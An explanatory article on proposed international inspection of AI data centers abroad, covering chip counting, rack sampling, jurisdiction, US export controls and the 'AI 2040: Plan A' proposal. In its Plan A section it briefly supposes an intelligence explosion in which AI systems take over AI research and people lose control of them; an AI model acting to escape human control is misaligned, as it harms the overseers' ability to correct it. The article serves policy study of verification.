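# International inspection of AI data centers located abroad

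## What would inspectors do at a data center, and why does its location matter?

International inspection of AI data centers is a proposed way to check whether countries keep agreements about artificial intelligence. Governments would send inspectors to the large computing sites, at home and abroad, where companies build and run AI models. Inspectors would check AI compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the work those chips do. Arms-control specialists call this kind of checking verification. Researchers have proposed many methods for it, but no group of governments has yet reported carrying out such an inspection.

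In a hypothetical example, a US company owns and operates a data center in Switzerland that holds 100,000 AI chips. The chips are a US design made in Taiwan, and customers in several countries rent time on them over the internet. The size is realistic. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025.

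Several governments have a stake in the Swiss building:

- Switzerland is the host state, the country on whose territory the data center stands. Its police and courts are the ones on the spot.
- The United States is the home state, the country whose company owns or operates the site.
- The United States is also the chip-exporting state, because it restricts where advanced chips of US design may go. Taiwan, where the factory stands, has export rules of its own.
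- The customers' states have companies, and perhaps public agencies, whose data and models sit on the machines.
- Rival powers, China above all, have no legal tie to the building and possibly the strongest wish to know what goes on inside it.

The hypothetical facility would put Switzerland in an unfamiliar position, as host to a foreign company's data center. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies with Swiss headquarters to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one position on Swiss territory. They caution that neither a company's headquarters nor a facility's location is enough to establish government control. Hosting the facility may also put Switzerland at risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

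### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built for the enormous volume of arithmetic that AI models require. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The hardware in the Swiss facility would therefore be worth billions.

The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside a model (its weights) until it performs well. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer users' requests. The same hardware can usually do both, so an inspector can't tell which kind of work a chip does just by looking at it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training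 and the other half for inference.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives several reasons to start with the chips. Unlike code and data, which anyone can copy, chips are physical objects that a government can count or withhold. Training an advanced model takes so many chips, in such large clusters, that the work is hard to hide. Few companies make the hardware, and one of them, Taiwan's TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

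Inspectors would naturally look first at large data centers, because the biggest training runs happen there today. That may change once a rule exists. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a government set on breaking a ban could split one large training run across many smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each. They conclude that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

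### Where the compute is and who owns it

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the most recent count by country, uses customs records and figures for domestic chip production. According to this count, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is still rising. The United States received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the European Union hosted less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025.

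These are shares of computing power. China's share of the world's AI chips is reportedly higher, at about 18%, because it relies more on weaker chips. To compare chips of different power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore have to record the model of each chip as well as the number of chips.

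Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The similarity to the 72% figure for American territory is a coincidence. The 71% includes chips that the five companies keep abroad and excludes those of other American owners, while the 72% includes all AI compute on US soil, whoever owns it.

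The gap between the two counts matters most outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in other countries. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. These percentages are rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects.

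Computing power can also be counted by user. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that these two leading AI developers rented nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies.

The Swiss facility would appear under Switzerland in the first count, under the United States in the second, and under several countries in the third. An agreement that capped "American compute" would have to specify which count applies. Of the three criteria, only location determines whose permission an inspector needs to enter. The law on that permission is complicated and is a separate question.

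### An inspection, step by step

First, the owner, or a government on its behalf, files a declaration with the site's address, a floor plan, the number and model of the chips, and the rack that holds each one. A data center reported in this way is a declared site. Inspectors would compare the building with the declaration, so the owner would have to keep the declaration current. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a year-old equipment list may no longer match what is in the building.

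MIRI's *Summary*, the research institute's informal digest of a report by its employees Scher and Thiergart, describes international inspectors visiting data centers to count chips, check them for tampering, audit security and set up cameras. None of this needs new technology, but someone has to let the inspectors in.

A company has already carried out roughly this kind of count, though not under a treaty. In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips. Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia found about 86,000 of them and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them denied housing any Megaspeed servers.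 After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia announced that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

The auditors noticed a shortfall only because they knew from other records how many chips to expect. If they had relied on the customer's word, they might have accepted 86,000 chips as the full number. Treaty inspectors could face the same problem. When a count runs over several buildings and several weeks, the owner could also, in principle, show them the same machines twice.

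Inspectors would close that loophole by recording the serial number of each chip they examine and comparing it with other records. For the Swiss facility, the numbers should match those on the Taiwanese factory's shipping list, the export and customs papers, and the owner's declaration. Printed labels are easy to copy, so inspectors would also want to read the identifier stored in each chip and look for signs of tampering.

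To learn what happens between visits, inspectors could put numbered seals on rack doors and storerooms, as nuclear inspectors do with containers of material. A broken seal would show that someone had opened the door, but not why. The reason will often be innocent, since chips fail and technicians replace them. The parties would therefore need a repair procedure, perhaps one in which staff photograph each swap and keep the broken part for the inspectors. Inspectors could also use cameras at the exits and loading docks. According to Scher and Thiergart, the cameras' main purpose is to ensure that declared chips do not leave the building.

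Some of this could eventually happen at a distance. A chip can exchange signals with servers in known places, and the delay roughly indicates its location. Tavenner (2026) writes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers increasingly see such location checks as a good way to detect smuggling. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. A well-equipped attacker who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be in Switzerland when it was somewhere else, and MIRI notes that today's chips are not built to withstand such an attacker.

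Finally, inspectors would check the records. Delivery notes and repair logs help confirm the chip count. Electricity bills and logs of what the chips have been running provide evidence of how the owner has used them, which is harder to establish.

### How many racks to open

Examining all 100,000 chips would be slow, and the owner would object to inspectors opening every cabinet. Checking a random sample takes much less time. If each rack holds 72 chips, as in one of Nvidia's current designs, the Swiss facility has about 1,400 racks.

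Let *p* be the share of racks that differ from the declaration, because chips are missing, say, or are of another model. If the inspectors pick *n* racks at random, the chance that every one of them matches is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one that differs is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 5% of the racks wrong and 60 racks checked, this comes to 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Sixty racks are only about 4% of the hall, so that is a very good return on the effort. With 1% of the racks wrong, the same check succeeds about 45% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. (The formula treats each pick as independent. Inspectors would not open the same rack twice, so the true chances are very slightly higher.)

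Five percent of the racks is 70 racks, or about 5,000 chips, which is the size of site that Scher and Thiergart imagine as one part of a secret, divided training run. One percent is 14 racks, or about 1,000 chips. To have a 95% chance of catching the smaller discrepancy in a single visit, inspectors would need to open around 270 racks, nearly a fifth of the racks in the building. They could also visit more than once. If the same 14 racks stayed wrong all year, inspectors who made four visits and opened a fresh random sample of 60 racks each time would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of them.

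This arithmetic holds only under conditions that an owner might try to break. The inspectors must choose the racks themselves, at the last moment, and the staff must have no time to move hardware between racks. The inspectors must also be able to recognise a wrong rack. Finally, the sample covers only the racks on the floor plan, so racks in a locked room that the plan leaves out have no chance of being picked.

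If all 60 racks match the declaration, including every serial number, the inspectors can be fairly confident that the hall contains roughly what the owner declared. But they have learned nothing about what the chips are used for, because a rack that answers customer emails for a bank looks the same as one that is training a forbidden model.

### Checking what the chips compute

Under the usual proposal for this part of the job, the data center keeps a register of everything its chips do, the inspectors test whether the register is true, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are unaccounted for to allow a violation. In a 30-day month, the Swiss facility has 72 million chip-hours available. If the inspectors can confirm 95% of them, 3.6 million are still unexplained, which is equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month. That might be harmless under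 a ban on only the very largest training runs, but far too much under a stricter rule.

Checking the register of jobs is harder than checking the list of chips. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the recorded jobs to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data center that all sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Inspectors could also monitor power use and network traffic from outside the chips. Both follow patterns, and large-scale training needs a great deal of traffic between groups of chips. But a government with money and engineers can disguise these patterns, and Scher and Thiergart expect that reading them would be difficult.

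They are more hopeful about a physical limit. Inspectors could leave a group of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections among themselves and only a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text requires little bandwidth. It could not take part efficiently in a larger training run, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing the owner's code. The drawback for the Swiss facility is that, wired like this, it could no longer sell large-scale training to its customers.

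Devices that would check a data center's computations without revealing them exist mainly as designs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that methods built into chips or attached to them will probably be open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. For now, inspectors could count chips much better than they could check what the chips are computing.

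Megaspeed rented some of its chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald explains that such rentals are generally legal under US rules as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company is headquartered in China. An inspector could have confirmed that all of those chips were where they should be without learning who was using them.

### Sites that nobody declared

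This section has so far covered only data centers that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues distinguish two tasks for a verifier, which are to account for how known data centers are used and to establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. A government that cannot cheat in Switzerland has more reason to cheat elsewhere, so success at the first task can make the second more urgent.

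Known sites may hold less than half of the world's AI compute. More than 60 very large AI data centers were operating or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Together they accounted for about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Inspectors who visited only these sites would miss the rest, most of which is presumably ordinary and legal, in smaller or less publicised buildings.

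Some AI compute is certainly hidden. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The wide range reflects how little outsiders can see of this trade. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the papers for a shipment of AI servers listed them as electric components.

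Because a hidden data center is hard to find, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the few factories that make them. Trade records can help with this tracking. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Baker and colleagues also point to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These sources need relatively little preparation, but their reliability is unknown against a government that uses only a small group of loyal people.

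Visits to declared sites help somewhat with this search. A chip that inspectors match to its serial number in Switzerland cannot be running in a secret data center in another country. If inspectors could count the chips at every declared site this way, they could subtract the total from the number the factories had shipped to estimate how many chips they still had to find.

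## Which governments can already demand access to a data center abroad?

Only the Swiss authorities can force the owner of a data center in Switzerland to let inspectors in to match serial numbers. Other governments can only act indirectly, by giving orders to companies at home or by attaching conditions to the chips. The United States has more of these powers than any other country.

### Making rules and entering buildings

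The starting rule comes from the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* ran into a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested and prosecuted a French officer, Lieutenant Demons. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over him, but the court ruled for Turkey.

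The judges held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. But they held that a state has wide freedom to apply its laws to events abroad, as long as its police and courts act at home. Turkey had met that condition because it made the arrest in a Turkish port, although the collision happened at sea.

Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's power to carry out official acts, such as arrests and searches. It normally ends at the state's border. The power to make rules reaches further, though many lawyers now think the court interpreted this power too broadly. They expect a state to have a real connection to whatever it regulates abroad, such as a company's nationality. The ban on carrying out official acts in another state without its consent is much less controversial.

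Congress could pass a law on how US companies run their data centers in Switzerland, and US courts could fine a parent company that broke it. But US agents could not search the site under a US warrant without Switzerland's consent. The owner could admit them as visitors, but only the Swiss state can consent to a foreign state's official acts on its territory. Swiss criminal law punishes some acts carried out without that consent. Switzerland could give its consent in a treaty, in a standing arrangement or for a single visit.

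### Orders to the parent company

A government that cannot enter a data center abroad can sometimes order its owner to hand over the data stored there. In 2013, US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled in its favor. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession or control, wherever they store it.

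In the Swiss case, a US court would send its order to the company's American head office. Staff there would copy the files from the Swiss servers over the network and give them to the investigators. No US official would enter Switzerland, so the US government could regard the procedure as taking place within the United States. The Swiss government might disagree, because the data would have left Switzerland without its permission.

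The CLOUD Act would be a poor tool for verification, however. Investigators use it in individual criminal cases, and it gives nobody a right to routine inspections. It might produce contracts, stored files and logs of what the chips have been running, if the company holds them in readable form, but it can't show whether the racks in the data center match the paperwork.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty binds the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. A company that operates in both China and the United States could therefore receive a US order to hand over data and a Chinese order to withhold it.

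Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's computing such laws can reach. Their estimate relies on the nationality principle, which allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The US government therefore has what they call a "jurisdictional hook" into a data center that a US company operates in another country.

The researchers searched country by country for data center projects and found them in 123 countries. They used an AI search tool to find sources, then reviewed the entries by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services. Chip counts are public for few projects, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

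US companies, as noted earlier, operated 48% of the investment outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues combined this figure with a market research firm's estimate that 54% of the world's hyperscale data center capacity (the capacity of the very large sites that cloud and internet companies run) is on US soil:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

By this estimate, the US government has a possible legal claim over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. The figure rises to 80% if the 48% is replaced with the American share of AI projects, 56%. China's reach is much shorter. Its companies operated 8% of the projects but only 5% of the investment, and almost none of the investment in AI projects. (These figures include Chinese operators inside China, and the researchers think that they are too low because public data on Chinese projects are scarce.)

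The 54% covers only hyperscale data centers and does not single out AI compute. With Epoch AI's figure of 72% for AI compute on US soil, the same calculation gives about 88%. That is probably too high, because it assumes that US companies operate more than half of the AI compute in China. Leaving out China's 10% lowers the result to about 82%.

These percentages measure possible claims, not control. The researchers found no operator for 36% of the investment. They note that a claim gives a government control only if the company cooperates, or if the government can enforce the claim or has an agreement with the other countries involved. They expect that the United States would have to negotiate with the host states. US officials could enter only the 54% of capacity located in the United States without asking a foreign government.

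### Conditions attached to the chips

The US government also has leverage over the Swiss facility through its hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on advanced AI chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) explains that when an exporter needs a licence for these chips, there is no legal presumption that the bureau will approve it.

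These controls also cover chips made abroad. According to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, even if the goods never enter the United States. Rules of this kind would cover the Taiwanese-made chips in the Swiss facility. After delivery, an owner may still need US permission to transfer a chip to another company in the same country, and nobody may knowingly use, store or service an illegally exported chip.

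The bureau expects sellers to do some of the checking. In guidance from May 2025, it told them to look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more. The Swiss facility would far exceed that threshold, since 100,000 chips drawing more than a kilowatt each would need over 100 megawatts. The bureau also told sellers to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud company can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. A seller may therefore know a good deal about a foreign data center even if no US official has visited it.

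It is less clear whether the Swiss facility would need a licence at all. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips worldwide and limited Switzerland's supply. On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule had still not been rescinded in February 2026, and the law firm Morgan Lewis warned that this or a later administration could still enforce it. In mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier reported that the bureau planned to formally rescind the rule by the end of the fiscal year in September.

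Without the Diffusion Rule, whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on where the chips are going and where the buyer has its headquarters. A US company that sent chips to its own site in Switzerland would probably not need one, and the US government would then have no licence to which it could attach inspection terms.

When exporters do need a licence, the bureau can impose conditions on the buyer's conduct. It used to refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, but now decides case by case. One of its conditions is that recipients screen their own customers to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. Nvidia's H200 is among the chips that can qualify, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

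In 2024 the bureau went further and opened a programme for trusted foreign data centers. They could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they accepted reporting duties and on-site reviews by US officials. The Diffusion Rule rewrote the programme, so its status is unclear.

The Bureau of Industry and Security and US prosecutors enforce these rules mainly within the United States. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* describes a March 2026 case in which prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. As in the *Lotus* case, much of the alleged conduct took place abroad, but the prosecution is in a US court.

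### End-use checks

US officials visit foreign buyers to check whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer said. These visits, called end-use checks, are the closest thing today to a government inspection of chips in another country. They cover many kinds of controlled goods, including AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks. A 2025 law requires the bureau to report on these checks to Congress every year, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

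The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the procedure. Specialists use shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports to choose high-risk shipments, buyers or destinations. An officer then visits the buyer to verify that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as intended. Because the specialists use shipping records, they could in principle select chips that needed no licence, such as those in the Swiss facility. After the visit, the specialists rate the check as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or restricted access to the building.

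The officers have no police powers abroad. They need the buyer to cooperate and the host state to at least accept the visit, and some host states want more control. Under a 2004 understanding, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and sends its own officials along, so it can delay a check without formally refusing it.

In October 2022 the bureau set deadlines for such delays. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days, the bureau would begin the process of placing the buyer on its Unverified List. After another 60 days, it would begin moving the buyer to the Entity List. A company on the Unverified List can no longer receive goods under exemptions from the licensing rules. Exporters need a licence to send a company on the Entity List nearly anything under US controls, and the bureau usually refuses.

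The threat seems to have worked. Two months later, the bureau took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General counted 62 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in fiscal year 2023. China also lifted its Covid restrictions that winter, which must have made visits easier, so the deadlines may be only part of the explanation.

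The number of checks fell back to 174 in 2024, when there were nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one check for every 10,000 exports. The bureau picks the shipments that look riskiest, which is better than checking the same number at random, but most Chinese buyers can expect never to see an inspector.

The auditors also found that the bureau had neglected checks it had already approved. Of 642 checks over five years, 99 were still open in its computer system. Officers had never carried out 23, and staff had missed the deadlines for closing the other 76, half of which had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases staff had not added Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results to the bureau's watch list, and in five they had not started a preliminary investigation. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. The auditors blamed weak management at the bureau,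 not obstruction by China, and the bureau accepted their recommendations.

The bureau does act on some failed checks. In April 2025 it put 18 entities on the Unverified List because it could not confirm that they were legitimate and reliable, Export Compliance Daily reported. Listing a company affects its future supplies but does not bring back the chips it already has. If Switzerland blocked a check, the facility could keep running its 100,000 chips, and the penalty would affect the owner later, when it needed spare parts or the next generation of hardware.

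### A law on tracking chips

As of December 8, 2026, no US law in force required exporters to verify the location of AI chips abroad, but Congress was close to passing one. That day, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would newly require companies to track their chips. The House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill takes some of its language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). The defence bill will probably pass, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

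A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, written assurances from companies and signals that reveal a chip's rough location. The final wording may differ.

If the department accepted written assurances, nobody would have to enter the Swiss facility. If it chose audits, private companies would probably carry them out. The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to create work for ten more federal employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, which would not pay for many visits to data centers around the world. The owner would presumably let the auditors in because its contract with the chip supplier required it. Whether private auditors who carry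 out a US legal requirement are performing an official act would be a delicate question in Switzerland.

The chip industry has reportedly given conflicting accounts of whether location tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

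Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds weaknesses in the committee's text. Rehman has no legal training, but quotes the relevant passages. The text calls for "periodic" audits and does not require surprise visits, so an owner who knew the date could move hardware out beforehand. The department would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not become compulsory until four years after the act passed.

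Rehman also notes that the text would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Treaty inspectors could use such a record to check an owner's declaration.

The defence bill could also give the US government a say in who rents the Swiss machines over the internet. Chris McGuire, a former official at the White House National Security Council, told Reuters that the bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Whether this would cover the Swiss machines depends on the details of the requirement.

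### The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The closest existing arrangements to an inspection agreement for AI data centers abroad are the technology partnerships that the United States concluded with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2025. Both countries want large numbers of US chips and have accepted American security terms to get them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the partnerships include commitments to ensure that chip exports are consistent with US national security.

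In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The administration said licences for the region would come with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

These official descriptions are too general to show whether US officials may enter the data centers, how much notice they must give, or whether they may open racks and read records of what the chips have been running. Outsiders also cannot tell who audits the companies' reports, what counts as a violation, or what would happen to the installed chips after one. US law generally keeps the details of export licences confidential, so the public may never find out.

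The bureau would enforce the terms, since they are conditions of US export licences. It can withhold the next shipment and penalise companies that break the rules. To send its officers into a data center in Abu Dhabi, it would still need the consent of the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati government may have consented in advance, but neither side has said so in the public descriptions.

The US government is seeking similar cooperation elsewhere. Its recent reciprocal trade agreements with several countries require them to align with US export controls and coordinate on enforcement. These commitments could make visits easier to arrange, but they do not by themselves give US officials access to any particular data center.

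The Gulf arrangements depend on American bargaining power, which will last only as long as the hosts want chips that they can't easily buy elsewhere. The published descriptions also include no role for China or an international inspectorate, so a Chinese official who suspected that a US company was training a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi would have to rely on assurances from the American or Emirati government.

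### What each government could demand in Switzerland

The table applies today's powers to the hypothetical Swiss facility, assuming that Switzerland has signed no special inspection agreement.

| Government | What it can compel today without Swiss consent | What needs Swiss consent |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, the host state | Entry, searches and the handover of records, where Swiss law provides for them | Not applicable, though a routine inspection of AI compute might need a new Swiss law |
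| United States, the home state and chip-exporting state | Data and records that the parent company controls, usually through a court order; compliance with US export rules; conditions on any chips that need a licence | End-use checks by US officials, searches and the seizure of chips |
| Taiwan, where the factory stands | Production and shipping records that the manufacturer holds in Taiwan; compliance with Taiwanese export rules | Any official inspection of the site |
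| The customers' states | Contracts, logs and data that their own companies hold or control | Any official inspection of the site |
| China, as a rival power | Information from Chinese companies, if any of them rent or service the machines | Any official inspection of the site |

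## Why put data centers in a third country for rivals to inspect?

A treaty could let Chinese inspectors enter a US company's data center in Switzerland, but it could also let them enter one in Texas. So there must be a further reason to build in a third country, meaning one other than the rivals whose computing is inspected.

Rivals might put data centers in a third country because inspectors could get in more easily, because both rivals could trust the host, or because one rival could destroy the other's machines if the agreement collapsed. These reasons favour different host countries.

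### Entry, trust and exposure

Governments dislike having a rival's officials on their soil, who might see things unrelated to the inspection. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises fictional scenarios in which this dislike decides the outcome. In one, China insists on checking American compliance itself, the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centers, and the talks fail. If the data centers were in a third country, Chinese inspectors could check them without entering the United States.

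Moving the machines would remove only part of the objection, though. A Chinese official in a server hall could learn the same secrets about chips and models in Switzerland as in Texas. The move would help a government worried about visitors near its military bases more than a company worried about espionage.

Both rivals need to trust the host country because it controls the territory around the data center. Its border officials decide whether an inspector gets a visa in time for a surprise visit, and its police could stop the owner from smuggling chips out. Each rival would want a host that wouldn't warn the owner about inspections or help the other side spy, which suggests choosing a country that depends on neither of them.

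If a data center is placed abroad so that a rival can destroy it at short notice, it needs to be close to the rival's forces and far from the owner's. A neutral host is no advantage for this purpose, and a host that is the rival's ally or weak neighbour may be better.

The table compares four possible locations for a US company's data center that China wants to check.

| Location | Would Chinese inspectors have to enter the United States? | Could both rivals trust the host? | Could Chinese forces quickly seize or destroy the site? |
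|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Yes | No, since the host is one of the rivals | Only by attacking the United States |
| Canada | No | Doubtful for China, since Canada is a US ally | No, since Canada is a NATO member next to the United States |
| Switzerland | No | Perhaps, since it is neutral | No, since NATO members surround most of it |
| Mongolia | No | Doubtful for the United States, since Mongolia sells most of its exports to China | Yes, since it borders only China and Russia |

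All three foreign sites would keep Chinese inspectors off US soil. Switzerland is the most likely to win both sides' trust, and Mongolia is the only one that Chinese forces could easily reach.

### How inspection would work under Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the best-known proposal to put data centers in third countries. It is a story set between 2027 and 2040, but the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen led the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group, has been the proposal's main public defender.

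The scenario is motivated by fear of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve so fast that people lose control of them. In the scenario, this process would lead to superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) soon after 2030 without a deal, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

The deal begins in 2029, when companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them. Within a year, governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute. Hamamoto puts that threshold at about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 280 million. Each side also sends inspectors to the other's infrastructure, and by the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. To find chips they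 can't trace through sales records, governments search satellite images and offer cash and amnesty to owners who come forward.

Meanwhile, all new training stops. Data centers may keep answering users' requests, but each side installs devices in the other's buildings to confirm that nobody is training a new model there.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the permanent arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Chip designers and factories would sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would watch the factories. The two governments would move all the chips they could find into licensed data centers, which Alexander calls "whitesites". Each side could send auditors to the other's whitesites to check that the monitoring equipment was in place and nobody had tampered with it.

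Alexander expects this equipment to be ready within one or two years, but Baker and colleagues were less confident about such devices.

A cruder check needs no new equipment. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that the two countries could send people to all the data centers today to confirm by touch that the chips were cold and switched off. Idle chips earn nothing, however. He thinks a crash program could have new, monitored data centers working in six to 18 months. His team estimates that the first round of hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% more.

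In the story, companies are allowed to train models again from 2030, but they have to publish their research. Anyone can read the training data centers' activity logs, while customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo pushed hard for this openness because he doesn't trust ordinary auditors to recognise dangerous work. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

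The authors accept that some chips will go uncounted. They considered a case in which the Chinese government builds a secret data center under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. Alexander reports their estimate that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small secret site could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the giant legal ones to get there in a few months, and so should worry even more about a world without a deal. This is a reasonable argument for a deal, but it doesn't help inspectors find a secret site.

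None of these inspections requires a third country. In the story, the 2029 inspections cover data centers already in the United States and China. The authors have a different reason for building abroad.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Kokotajlo describes the foreign sites as a safeguard in case the deal breaks down. If companies were a year away from superintelligence in 2029, then by 2033, with much more compute, they might be only a month away. Ending the deal then could start a more dangerous race than the one the deal had stopped. The plan is to get rid of the data centers built after the deal if it fails, so that both countries return roughly to where they started.

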